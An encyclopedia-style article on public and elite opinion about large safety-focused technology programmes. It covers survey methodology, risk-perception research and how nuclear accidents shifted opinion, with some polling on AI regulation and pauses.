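# Public opinion and elite attitudes towards large safety-focused technology programmes

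## The programmes, the people asked and the questions put to them

A safety-focused programme is a large state or international effort to develop or control a powerful technology, whose stated aims include protection from that technology's dangers. Taxpayers usually fund the programme for years and have to trust an operator whose work they cannot easily check. A government that proposes one therefore needs some consent from voters, legislators or at least the experts who would do the work. Pollsters and political scientists have studied that consent since 1945, first for atomic energy, later for spaceflight, nuclear power and missile defence, and in the past few years for artificial intelligence (AI).

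### Sorting the programmes

The programmes differ most obviously in purpose. A government may want to develop a technology, protect people from one that an adversary holds, or control one through common rules. Ownership also matters, because states that share a programme have to agree on decisions that a single state could make alone. It also matters whether the public knew about a programme while it was under way, because people cannot support or oppose a programme they have not heard of.

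The Manhattan Project was the American effort, with British and Canadian help, to develop the atomic bomb. The public learned of it only when the first bomb fell on Hiroshima in August 1945. Apollo, which landed people on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, was also one state's development programme, but Congress funded it openly. The Baruch Plan, which the United States publicly proposed to the United Nations in 1946, would have created an international authority to own or manage all dangerous atomic activity. The Strategic Defense Initiative, which Ronald Reagan announced on television in 1983, was an American research programme to develop a shield against nuclear missiles. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European states founded in 1954, develops knowledge and instruments jointly and openly. Proposed AI projects range from a single government building the most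 advanced systems to international control. *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, proposes international control that would delay superintelligence (an AI system that would exceed human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks) until 2040 and make all AI research public.

Some of these cases fit the definition badly. Apollo's main aim was prestige and CERN's was physics, not protection from a dangerous technology. They are still useful comparisons, because Apollo shows what voters think of a very large bill and CERN shows how states share one. The Manhattan Project had no publicly stated aims until it had succeeded, so no poll could record what Americans thought of building a bomb beforehand. Describing the cases under a common scheme also does not make them alike. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course.

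### Whose opinion

The mass public is all adults or voters, whether or not they follow the subject. The attentive public is the minority who follow it regularly but do not take part in deciding policy. The policy elite are the officials, legislators, advisers, leading experts and executives who decide policy or argue about it in public. Jon Miller, an American political scientist, applied a layered scheme like this to science in *The American People and Science Policy* (1983), and Thomas Graham, another political scientist, later estimated the size of each layer.

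In Miller's surveys, people counted as attentive to a subject only if they reported a high interest in it, felt well informed about it and kept up with news of it. Attentiveness is specific to a subject, so someone who follows missile defence closely may not know what a particle collider is for.

An ordinary national poll measures the opinion of the mass public. A sample of a thousand would include at most a handful of the policy elite. The attentive public would be a minority, so the headline figure would mostly reflect everyone else's views. Finding out what officials or experts think requires a separate survey. A poll of "likely voters" also covers a different population, because it leaves out adults who are unlikely to vote.

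### Five things "support" can mean

People who say they support a programme may mean quite different things, and each calls for its own question.

| What "support" means | A question that would measure it |
|---|---|
| Approval in principle | Do you favour or oppose this programme? |
| Priority over other issues | Which of these problems should the government deal with first? |
| Willingness to pay | Would you vote for it if it added $50 a year to your taxes? |
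| Trust in the operator | How confident are you that this agency would run it safely? |
| Acceptance of a site nearby | Would you accept the facility within ten miles of your home? |

Support for a programme's goals can be much wider than support for spending more on it, as American polls on space show. In a 2018 poll by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, 72% of adults called it essential that the United States remain a world leader in space exploration, SpaceNews reported. The same year, another survey asked 2,348 American adults about government spending on space. According to the National Science Board's *Public assessment of spending on space, by respondent characteristic* (2020), 21% thought it was too little, 45% about right and 23% too much. Among people with graduate degrees, 29% said "too little", compared with 9% of those who had not finished high school. This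 question still didn't measure willingness to pay, because nobody told respondents what space cost them or what more of it would cost.

A majority can support a drastic measure on an issue that is a low priority for them, or has low salience, as political scientists call it. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated that 51% of American adults would support a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25% would oppose it. In the same survey, 72% worried about AI's harms only a little or not at all in daily life, and 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% picked nuclear war. These figures are more than three years old and are weak evidence of current opinion.

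Trust is likewise distinct from approval, since people can support regulation but doubt those who would carry it out. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviews surveys in which British support for regulating AI reached 80% in 2022. A year later, 68% of British adults had little or no confidence in their government's ability to regulate it effectively, and only 18% were confident that technology companies would develop it responsibly. Acceptance of a site is a further step, because the burdens of a reactor, a waste store or a data centre fall on one district while the benefits are spread across the country.

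### What distorts an answer

Some people answer survey questions on which they had no view until they were asked. The case for taking these non-attitudes seriously goes back to *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964), which used interviews with the same American voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Their answers to identical questions correlated only weakly from one round to the next, and the correlation over four years was about as strong as the correlation over two. If people were gradually changing their minds, a correlation of 0.3 over two years should shrink to about 0.09 over four (0.3 × 0.3). If instead three people in ten held a fixed view and the other seven answered at random, it would stay at 0.3 however long the gap. Converse's results were closer to the second pattern.

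*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* reanalysed the same interviews and rejected the conclusion that only 20 to 30% of Americans had true attitudes, arguing that a person's answers can vary over time without the attitude being absent or random. People with a settled leaning will also give varying answers to a vague question. Both accounts can fit the correlations, but the choice between them matters for a subject as unfamiliar as superintelligence, because variation around a real leaning mostly cancels out in a large sample, whereas random answers pull the total towards an even split.

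Survey respondents without a view tend to agree with the statement put to them, so their answers do not always scatter evenly. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes this tendency as stronger among less educated and less informed respondents, and when an interviewer is present. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* adds that it distorts correlations between beliefs as well as estimates of how many people hold them, so two opinions may seem related only because the same people said yes to both.

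Insincere respondents make this worse in online opt-in polls, where people sign up themselves, often for a reward. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) asked 11,114 opt-in respondents questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. Ten per cent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used a social media platform that Pew had made up. Before any screening, 7% of the sample answered yes to at least ten of fifteen yes-or-no questions. This fell to 1% once Mercer removed everyone who had failed a trap question, but he also notes that many of the usual attention checks miss most bogus respondents and catch some honest ones. If people who say yes to everything make up 7% of a sample, they cannot create an 80% majority, but they can easily create a small minority. This is one reason to distrust any opt-in poll that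 finds 6% of people in favour of something outlandish.

Surveys about AI still use the agree-or-disagree form. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, and that their country should work with others on global problems "even if this reduces" its national sovereignty. The second statement is harder to agree with automatically because it mentions a loss of sovereignty, but a respondent inclined to agree can still do so. Pollsters can also reverse the wording. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 71% of people worldwide disagreed with the statement that AI regulation is not needed. If yes-saying affected that result at all, it should have made the majority smaller.

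Wording changes answers even among people who are paying attention. In January 2003, 68% of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq. When Pew Research Center added "even if it meant that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties" to the question, support fell to 43%. Like the shorter question, most proposals for large technology programmes reach the public with the benefits stated and the drawbacks left out.

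The effect of wording is harder to measure when the two wordings come from different polls. Rethink Priorities found 51% support for a pause on AI research, after YouGov, a polling firm, had found 58 to 61%. Rethink Priorities suggested that its more neutral wording might explain the difference. One YouGov version cited more than a thousand signatories to an open letter for a pause, while Rethink Priorities referred to "some" technology leaders and added that others disagreed. But another YouGov version also included a statement of opposition, and it still found 60% support. Wording may therefore explain only part of the difference, and differences in sample and answer options the rest. A split sample avoids this problem because the pollster gives each wording to a random half of the same respondents, so a gap larger than chance can come only from the wording.

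The order of questions affects the answers because people still have the earlier questions in mind. In December 2008, Pew asked Americans whether they were satisfied with the way things were going in the country. Seventy-eight per cent were dissatisfied when the question came by itself, and 88% when it came straight after one about George W. Bush's performance as president. A pollster who asks about AI accidents before asking about an international AI project could well get a different answer from one who asks about medical research first.

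An advocacy group or company that sponsors a poll can influence the result without inventing responses, because it chooses the subject, writes the statements, sets their order and decides which figure goes in the headline. Langer Research, an American polling firm, warns that question wording "opens the door to manufactured data". The sponsor may act in good faith, since people who have thought hard about an issue tend to find their own description of it neutral. A reader's best protection is the full questionnaire with every result, including those the sponsor left out of the press release.

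### What a forced choice corrects, and what it adds

In a forced-choice question, people pick between stated alternatives instead of agreeing or disagreeing with one. This prevents people's tendency to agree from skewing the answers. The question also includes the opposing case, which makes it closer to the choice a legislature faces.

One drawback of forced-choice questions is that the results depend on the alternative offered. In January 2002 Pew asked half of a sample whether it was more important for President Bush to focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 52% chose domestic. For the other half Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", and the share choosing domestic policy fell to 33%, although the wording of that option had not changed. A forced-choice figure therefore shows how many people prefer an option to one particular alternative, and it should not be read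 as the overall level of support for that option.

When a question offers two options, the pollster writes both and can pair a favoured policy with a weak alternative. People who would prefer a third policy can't say so. People with no view can pick an option as easily as they can agree with a statement. Offering "not sure" helps with this only if readers notice how many choose it.

### A margin of error, worked through

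Even a perfect question leaves the error that comes from asking some people instead of everyone. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely American voters, has a published margin of 4.2 points. For a simple random sample the usual 95% margin, at its widest, is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,007) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 points.

The published margin is larger, most likely because of weighting. Pollsters count some respondents as more than one person and others as less than one so that the sample matches the population in traits such as age and education, and this makes the estimates vary more. The design effect is the ratio of the actual variance to that of a simple random sample of the same size. Variance is proportional to the square of the margin, so a published margin of 4.2 points, against 3.09 for a simple random sample, implies a design effect of (4.2 /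 3.09)², or about 1.85. Dividing 1,007 by 1.85 gives an effective sample of about 545, which means the poll has about as much chance error as a simple random sample of 545 people.

Comparisons between groups suffer more. On one item, about an off switch for powerful AI systems, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed. The poll had about 339 Republicans. Assume as many Democrats and the same design effect in both groups, and each has an effective size of about 183. The margin on the difference is then

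1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12 / 183 + 0.83 × 0.17 / 183) ≈ 0.072, or 7.2 points.

The five-point gap could thus be anything from a two-point Republican lead to a twelve-point Democratic lead. Without the design effect, the margin of error would be 5.3 points, still slightly wider than the gap. The institute would have needed roughly 700 respondents in each party to reduce that margin to five points.

The responses to this item do not show that Democrats were keener on an off switch than Republicans. The AI Policy Institute heads its own discussion with the claim that partisan differences are negligible, but the responses do not establish that either, because a real gap of ten points would fall within the margin of error. They do show that large majorities of both parties agreed with the statement.

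Even that reading assumes a random sample, but the institute recruited respondents from opt-in web panels and gave less weight to those who failed attention checks. A margin of error does not account for the difference between people who join such panels and people who do not, and a larger sample from the same panels would not reduce that difference.

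## How people judge a technology they hardly know

People who cannot explain how a reactor or a genetically modified crop works may still have a real leaning for or against it. They can judge it by how frightening it sounds, whether they like the idea, whether they trust those in charge, and whether it fits their values. Since the 1970s, psychologists have built a theory around each of these cues. The theories overlap a good deal but differ on what would happen if people learned more.

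### Dread and unfamiliarity

Engineers tend to compare hazards by how many people they kill each year, but this could not explain why many Americans in the 1970s worried more about nuclear power than about cars. The American psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues therefore asked people to rate hazards on many qualities besides deadliness, an approach they called the psychometric paradigm. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) brings together studies in which respondents rated dozens of hazards, from bicycles to reactor accidents, on up to 18 qualities, including whether people ran the risk by choice, whether scientists understood it and whether it could kill many people at once. Respondents also rated how risky each hazard was overall and how strictly the government should regulate it.

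Slovic's team averaged the answers to give each hazard one score for each quality, then looked for qualities whose scores rose and fell together across hazards. Hazards that people rated as uncontrollable also tended to be rated as catastrophic, fatal and unfairly distributed. The team summarised these qualities in a single number, or factor, which they called dread. A separate factor covered hazards that people thought new, invisible, slow to do harm and poorly understood by science. The analysis used more than 50,000 individual ratings from 1978 and 1979, and a repeat in 1987 gave similar results.

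The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people judged it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Unfamiliarity was a much weaker predictor. Experts' risk ratings mostly followed expected deaths instead.

Averaging people's ratings makes such patterns look stronger than they are in any one person's mind. For *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) asked 26 Australian students to rate hazards for risk and benefit at their own pace. The students' average risk and average benefit ratings had a correlation of −0.62 across 21 hazards. When the correlation was calculated separately for each student, it averaged only −0.33. Dread may therefore be a fairly good predictor of which hazards the public fears, but a much weaker predictor of which people fear them.

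The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg also thought the two factors left something out, and he added qualities such as whether people see a technology as immoral or as interfering with nature. Another problem is that dreading something already means thinking it very risky, so part of the correlation between dread and judged risk is built into the questions.

### One feeling behind two judgements

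Very dangerous technologies are usually useful too, because few people would tolerate a dangerous one that did no good. Yet the riskier people think a technology is, the less useful they usually think it is. Finucane's team proposed that people derive both judgements from a general good or bad feeling about the technology, and called this shortcut the affect heuristic.

They tested it on 213 students at the University of Oregon, who rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Each student then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. Students were randomly assigned to read only texts describing high benefits, low benefits, high risks or low risks. The high-benefit text on nuclear power, for example, mentioned freedom from oil imports and an almost unlimited supply, but not safety. Someone who judged risk and benefit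 separately would have no reason to change their risk rating after reading it.

Most average ratings moved as the theory predicted. After people read the low-risk text about nuclear power, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their rating of its benefit, which the text didn't mention, rose from 5.25 to 6.02. The unmentioned rating moved in the predicted direction in ten of the twelve combinations of text and technology, and both exceptions involved low-benefit texts. Individual answers fit the prediction less consistently. The texts shifted the rating they addressed in the intended direction only half the time. Even in those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time and the opposite way 23% of the time.

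In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 1,552 American and British adults and the same three technologies. They measured how far the ratings moved as well as how often.

| Subject of the text | Rating the text left out | Predicted change | Average change, ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| High benefit | Risk | Fall | −0.62 |
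| Low benefit | Risk | Rise | −0.14 |
| High risk | Benefit | Fall | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | Rise | +0.74 |

Information about benefits alone lowered judged risk by about 0.6 points. Information that played down the benefits made readers think the technologies less useful, but it didn't raise judged risk. Efendic and colleagues suggest that a dull benefit may not stir much feeling, or that people know useless technologies are seldom very dangerous. This difference matters to campaigners, because praising a technology's uses can make it seem safer, but calling it useless doesn't seem to make it look more dangerous.

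Neither experiment showed that feelings cause the shift. People may read "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good", or infer one quality from the other by reasoning. Finucane's team had tried to narrow this down by giving other students about five seconds for each rating, which should leave less time for reasoning. The mean correlation between each student's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, but with 54 students in all, the difference was only borderline significant. The link between the two judgements is well supported, but the idea that feelings explain it is less so. Participants gave their second ratings straight after reading, so the experiments can't show whether the changes last.

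### Trust in place of knowledge

People who know too little to judge a hazard can base their opinion on how much they trust those who manage it. The psychologist Michael Siegrist tested this idea on gene technology with a survey of 1,001 Swiss citizens. *The Influence of Trust and Perceptions of Risks and Benefits* (Siegrist, 2000) sets out a model in which trust affects acceptance only indirectly. In this model, people who trust the institutions using the technology see more benefit and less risk in it, and these two perceptions determine whether they accept it.

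The model fitted the survey very well, but trust cannot explain why women perceived less benefit from the technology than men did and were less willing to accept it. Women reported more trust than men and saw about as much risk.

Trust should matter most to people who know little about a technology. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, asked 91 people about a range of hazards and the authorities responsible for them. Greater trust was associated with lower judged risk for hazards that participants knew little about, but not for those they knew well. This is the clearest evidence that trust substitutes for knowledge, but the sample was small.

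Sjöberg thought trust in managers was a minor influence. People can believe that an agency is honest and competent and still doubt that anyone understands the technology well enough. *The Effects of Epistemic Trust and Social Trust on Public Acceptance of Genetically Modified Food* reviews later work in which trust in the science itself, or epistemic trust, was more strongly linked to judged risk than trust in the people in charge was. The distinction matters more for new technologies, because a good safety record can't reassure people about effects nobody has had time to observe.

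Trust may also result from opinion rather than cause it. Researchers gave people material on genetically modified beer and yoghurt and attributed it to an industry association, a consumer organisation or a government source. The source made little difference to attitudes, but people tended to trust sources whose message matched what they already thought about modified food. Two decades after his Swiss survey, Siegrist (2021) conceded in *Trust and Risk Perception* that most studies of the subject were surveys that reveal little about causes, and he called for experiments on whether trust follows from attitudes.

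### Same information, different conclusions

Learning about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, once seemed to make people approve of it. In December 2006, 81% of Americans who had heard some or a lot about it thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47% of those who had heard little or nothing. Several pollsters inferred that support would grow as more people learned about it, an idea that *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009) calls the familiarity hypothesis.

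Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, expected information to divide people instead. Their theory, cultural cognition, holds that people tend to believe claims about a danger that fit their idea of a good society. Individualists, who dislike restraints on markets, have a motive to doubt that industry's products are harmful, while communitarians, who put the group first, find it easier to accept that they are. Kahan's team also expected egalitarians to believe in technological risks more readily than people who favour hierarchy.

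The team drew 1,862 American adults from a research panel. About 1,500 of them read only a short definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on its possible benefits, such as stronger materials and better medical treatments, and one on its possible risks, such as harm from inhaled particles and invisible monitoring devices. Everyone then rated the balance of risks and benefits on a four-point scale, with higher scores meaning more benefit.

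The information made almost no difference to the overall average, which was 2.66 without it and 2.65 with it. However, hierarchical individualists averaged 2.65 without the information and 2.81 with it, while egalitarian communitarians averaged 2.73 without it and 2.57 with it. Egalitarian communitarians were therefore 0.08 higher than hierarchical individualists without the information and 0.24 lower with it.

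The evidence counts against the familiarity hypothesis, which holds that learning about a technology makes people less worried about it. People who knew about nanotechnology were also less worried than others about private gun ownership, mad cow disease and pornography, and their knowledge of nanotechnology is very unlikely to have caused that. A more plausible explanation is that some people's outlook makes them both curious about new technology and relaxed about risk.

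The evidence for polarisation is modest. A quarter of a point is a small gap on a four-point scale, and if the four cultural types were about equal in size, each had fewer than 90 people in the informed group. Kahan and colleagues also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to call a difference significant if it lies in the expected direction, but the contrast between hierarchs and egalitarians was still significant only at the lenient 10% level. The experiment is good evidence that balanced information need not produce agreement, but much weaker evidence that every new technology will divide people by their values.

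### Three technologies that took different paths

In 1996, British supermarkets began selling a labelled genetically modified (GM) tomato paste, which was cheaper than ordinary paste and sold well. By 1999 they had withdrawn it, and European governments had stopped approving new GM crops. Eurobarometer, the European Commission's survey series, found more opposition to GM food in most member states in 1999 than in 1996. Knowledge had barely changed, with only about 35% of respondents in both years correctly rejecting the statement that GM tomatoes contain genes while ordinary ones do not.

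So people were eating GM food before they turned against it, and learning more biology didn't cause the change. A loss of trust is a more likely cause. In March 1996, after years of reassurance, the British government admitted a probable link between mad cow disease and a fatal human illness. Unlabelled GM soya from the United States arrived that autumn. The timing fits Siegrist's account but isn't enough to establish it.

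Trust also doesn't explain why Europeans in the same surveys were more willing to accept gene technology in medicine than in food. *Differential Acceptance of Technology*, a German study, suggests that people's general fears about a technology no longer determine their view of a particular application when they expect large benefits from it and know of no close substitute. Anyone uneasy about a GM tomato can buy an ordinary one, but a patient may have no alternative to a new drug.

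European worry about GM food seems to have faded since 2010. That year, 66% of Eurobarometer respondents said they were worried about GM organisms in food. In 2019, 27% picked GM ingredients from a list of possible concerns. The change of question probably explains some of that drop, because people who are mildly worried about everything will not tick every item on a list.

Cultural cognition does not explain attitudes to GM food well, at least in the United States. A 2016 Pew Research Center survey found that 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats thought GM foods were worse for health than other foods. Party is only a rough stand-in for Kahan's cultural types, but if values divided Americans on this issue, the two parties' answers should have differed somewhat more.

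Nanotechnology never became a public controversy on that scale. Manufacturers put nanomaterials into sunscreens, clothing and sports equipment, so here too many people used the technology before they knew about it. In the 2010 Eurobarometer only 46% of Europeans had heard of nanotechnology, against 84% for GM food. John Gastil, a member of Kahan's team, had told the Nanotechnology Project that attitudes might divide as they had over nuclear power and climate change once the subject became more prominent. It did not, so his forecast has not had a proper test. The case does show that a technology can spread for years while most people remain unaware of it and unconcerned.

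In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans thought in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, went against God's will. Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in England in July 1978. A Gallup poll a few weeks later found that 60% of Americans favoured IVF, and more than half said they would use it themselves if they could not otherwise have a child. The two polls asked different questions, so we can't tell from them how much opinion changed, but it is hard to doubt that it became more favourable.

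People approved of IVF before any American clinic had delivered an IVF baby and before anyone knew the long-term effects on the children. They had seen one healthy baby, a benefit that was easy to grasp and, for many infertile couples, had no close substitute. This fits the affect heuristic, and it fits the German study even better. Some moral objections remain, however. In Gallup's 2024 poll, 82% of Americans called IVF morally acceptable, but only 49% said the same of destroying the spare embryos it often leaves.

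### A new, remote programme known mainly for its risks

Suppose a government proposes a programme to contain a technology that few people have seen, that plays no part in their daily lives, and that they have heard of mainly as a danger. Slovic's evidence suggests that novelty alone would not create much demand for regulation. Demand would depend on whether people pictured the harm as catastrophic and out of their control. His ratings predict that people who did would want strict rules, but they are weak evidence of whether those people would pay for a programme or rank it above other problems.

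The affect experiments suggest a difficulty for any programme that aims to develop the technology as well as contain it, though not for one that only restricts it. In the replication, reading a text about risks alone lowered people's ratings of the benefits by about one point in ten, the largest of the four indirect effects. Warnings that build support for controls may therefore reduce support for development. If sponsors respond by advertising the benefits, people may judge the risks to be lower and see less need for protection.

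Trust should matter a lot, because people cannot inspect a remote programme themselves. According to *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment* (2026), trust is needed most when some people control a risk and others are exposed to it. On that view, a respected operator would start with an advantage. If Sjöberg is right, though, the advantage is limited, because the operator can vouch for its own conduct but not for science that does not exist yet.

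Cultural cognition implies that early polls are a poor guide to later ones. The average could stay steady while two groups' views move apart, as happened in the nanotechnology experiment. It is harder to predict which group would support the programme, because Kahan's team measured views of a technology, not of a remedy. An individualist might accept that the danger is real and still oppose creating a large state authority to deal with it. The histories of GM food in America and of nanotechnology also suggest that information alone may not be enough to divide the public, and that a lasting split may develop only after politicians or campaigners take opposite sides.

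## How accidents and energy needs changed opinion on nuclear power

Civil nuclear power has the longest polling record of any technology that governments have both promoted and tried to keep safe. It has had three accidents that nearly everyone heard about, so researchers can compare opinion before and after each. Support fell sharply in some countries and hardly moved in others. In the United States, opposition was growing before the first accident, and one of the steeper falls in support came in 2016, five years after the last accident.

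### American opinion since the 1950s

Pollsters in the 1950s did not ask Americans about nuclear power. *Public Attitudes Toward Nuclear Power*, a 1984 review by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, reports that fewer than a quarter of the public opposed it in the early 1960s. The early opponents objected mainly to the warm water that plants released into streams, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*. Between 1976 and 1979, slightly over half of Americans wanted more plants built and about 28% did not. By 1983, only about a third wanted more plants, and over half opposed building more.

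*Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, by the sociologist Eugene Rosa, cites a March 1999 poll in which 26% favoured building more plants and 60% opposed it. That same month, 42% were in favour when a pollster presented nuclear power as a way to deal with the pollution that causes climate change. In another March poll, 45% supported the use of nuclear energy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says*.

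These differences make the recent recovery harder to judge. In Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.*, 61% of Americans favoured the use of nuclear energy in March 2025. Comparing that with Rosa's 26% would overstate the change, because people can favour using nuclear energy without wanting another plant. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* covers new plants specifically, and it also shows a large rise. Gallup (2026) asked a different question in March, about how much emphasis the country should put on nuclear power.

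| Subject of the question | Pollster | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Building more plants | Several, in OTA's review | Just over half in 1976–79, about a third in 1983 |
| Use of nuclear energy | Gallup | 57% in 1994, 62% in 2010, 44% in 2016, 61% in 2025 |
| Building more plants | Pew Research Center | 43% in 2020, 59% in 2025 |
| More national emphasis on nuclear power | Gallup | 37% in 2013, 32% in 2019, 46% in 2026 |
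| A plant "in your area" | Gallup | 34% in 2001, 45% in 2026 |

The 46% in 2026 does not show a fall from 61%, because another 26% wanted the same emphasis as now, and many of them presumably favour the existing plants. Pollsters can also get different results from nearly identical questions. Bisconti Research (2026), a firm that specialises in opinion on nuclear energy, asked almost the same question as Gallup had in 2025 and found 77% in favour, compared with Gallup's 61%. Opinion is unlikely to have moved 16 points in a year, so the sample or questions asked earlier in the survey probably account for much of the gap.

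### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. The radiation that escaped gave people nearby far less than their normal yearly dose. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reports that in Harris polls, supporters of building more plants led opponents by 26 points before the accident and by one point shortly afterwards. The lead recovered to 19 points by August, disappeared for a time in the autumn around the publication of an official inquiry, and stood at 12 points in January 1980. Opposition grew by about seven points over the whole period.

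Judgements of safety changed even less. Just after the accident, 30% of Americans told Harris that nuclear plants were "not so safe", only two points more than in October 1978. The share who called them very or somewhat safe rose from 64% to 67%, although fewer chose "very". On this evidence, most people had not come to see more danger, although the risk theories of the 1970s and 1980s imply that this is why support would fall. Americans did lose confidence in the operator, and consistent majorities accused the company of hiding the danger from the public.

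Opposition to nuclear power had started to grow before the Three Mile Island accident. In the Harris poll, supporters had once outnumbered opponents by three to one, but by October 1978 the ratio had fallen to two to one. In the same month, 56% opposed a plant in their own community and 35% favoured one, a sharp reversal from earlier years. CBS News and the New York Times repeated the question about local plants shortly after the accident and got almost the same result.

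The bigger fall in support came later. Bisconti Research's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* dates it to about 1982, when the energy crisis had passed and people no longer saw a need for new plants. OTA put more weight on rising construction costs, badly run plants and further incidents, such as the rupture of steam generator tubes at a plant in New York State in January 1982. Both accounts fit the dates, but neither has been properly tested. On both accounts, one accident was not enough to turn a majority against nuclear power for good.

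Reactions to the same news varied across other countries. Opposition rose considerably in Canada and Sweden, hardly changed in Japan and West Germany, and if anything fell in France, according to Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World*. Although 76% of the French called the accident serious or catastrophic, opposition there continued to fall, as it had since 1977.

### Chernobyl

The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986 spread radioactive fallout over much of Europe. *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* (1989) reports on a sample of Dutch citizens. A researcher happened to have questioned them two months before the accident, and questioned them again one month, six months and nineteen months after it. The study is better evidence than any pair of separate polls because it questioned the same people each time, so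 differences between samples cannot explain the change. Support dropped after one month and had partly recovered after six, but by the end of 1987 attitudes were more hostile than at any earlier point in the study. The participants also thought a catastrophic accident at a Dutch plant increasingly likely, and gradually saw fewer benefits in nuclear power.

After the Chernobyl accident, average opinion in the Dutch national election study moved sharply against new nuclear plants and stayed there for about a decade, according to Good Authority's *Nuclear Accidents and Support for Nuclear Power*. The Netherlands held an election within weeks of the accident, and parties opposed to nuclear power tried to make it an election issue. The study's panel has no comparison group of people who never heard of the accident, so it cannot separate the effect of the accident from that of the political argument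 that followed.

The evidence from Sweden is closer to an experiment, because wind and rain determined where the Chernobyl fallout landed. Mehic (2023), in *The Electoral Consequences of Environmental Accidents*, matched an annual national survey to fallout levels in respondents' home municipalities. Just after the accident, support for nuclear power in places with fallout was significantly lower than one would expect from attitudes before 1986. That difference began to shrink in the late 1980s, although the Green vote in those places remained higher in most later elections. This is the strongest causal evidence on any of the three accidents, but it measures only the extra effect of local fallout. It does not capture changes in opinion that occurred across the whole country, such as those caused by news coverage.

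Experts disagree about how much Chernobyl changed American opinion. Rosa argues that Americans were ambivalent after Three Mile Island and that Chernobyl turned them firmly against nuclear power, while Bisconti Research describes a slight dip in support that was over by the autumn. Both could be partly right, depending on the question asked, but Rosa attributes too much of the opposition to Chernobyl. Over half of Americans already opposed new plants in 1983, and according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Nuclear Energy*, fewer than 30% favoured them in the years before Chernobyl.

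### Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and caused a major nuclear accident. Within weeks, pollsters asked people in dozens of countries whether they favoured nuclear energy now and whether they had favoured it before the earthquake. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Latré, Perko and Thijssen, 2017) analysed answers from 23,331 people in 41 countries, excluding Japan. Support fell from 51% to 46.5%. The drop was 14 points in China and 12 in South Korea, but only one in Colombia.

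Respondents gave the "before" figure from memory, after questions that reminded them of the tsunami and the nuclear accident. Latré and colleagues think this probably exaggerated the change. The Dutch panel gives another reason for caution, because the attitude changes people reported there were only weakly related to the actual changes.

It is also unclear why some countries reacted more than others. An earlier analysis of the same poll concluded that support fell more in countries farther from Japan. Latré and colleagues used a more suitable statistical model and found that support fell more in countries closer to Japan, but this result disappeared when they removed China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Vietnam from the sample. Support also fell more in countries that were building reactors, but only when the sample included China and Russia. A country's existing dependence on nuclear power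 made no difference.

The widest contrast is between Japan and Britain. *Public perceptions of climate change and energy futures* (Poortinga, Aoyagi and Pidgeon, 2013) compared Japanese surveys from 2007 and July 2011 with British ones from 2005, 2010 and August 2011. Trust in nuclear safety and regulation collapsed in Japan, while British attitudes hardly changed. The last British survey was online and the earlier two were face to face, which could hide a small change in attitudes but not a collapse.

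Siegrist and Visschers (2013), in *Acceptance of nuclear power*, surveyed the same 463 Swiss people in the autumn before the Fukushima accident, immediately after it and again in October 2011. Acceptance fell, though Rudolf (2014), in *Public preference of electricity options*, calls the effect only moderate. In France, opposition fell during 2011 and 2012, which Brouard, Gougou and colleagues (2013), in *A Campaign Effect*, attribute to the election campaign. In the United States, supporters continued to outnumber opponents in Gallup's polls until 2015.

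### Germany left and Britain stayed

In October 2010 the German government abandoned a phase-out of nuclear power that an earlier government had enacted. After Fukushima it faced large demonstrations, and within months it restored the phase-out, with 2022 as the final year. Opinion had turned against nuclear power especially strongly among the governing parties' own supporters. Germany shut its last reactors in April 2023, slightly late. The British government kept its plans to expand nuclear power after the accident, and its safety regulator saw no reason to curtail existing plants.

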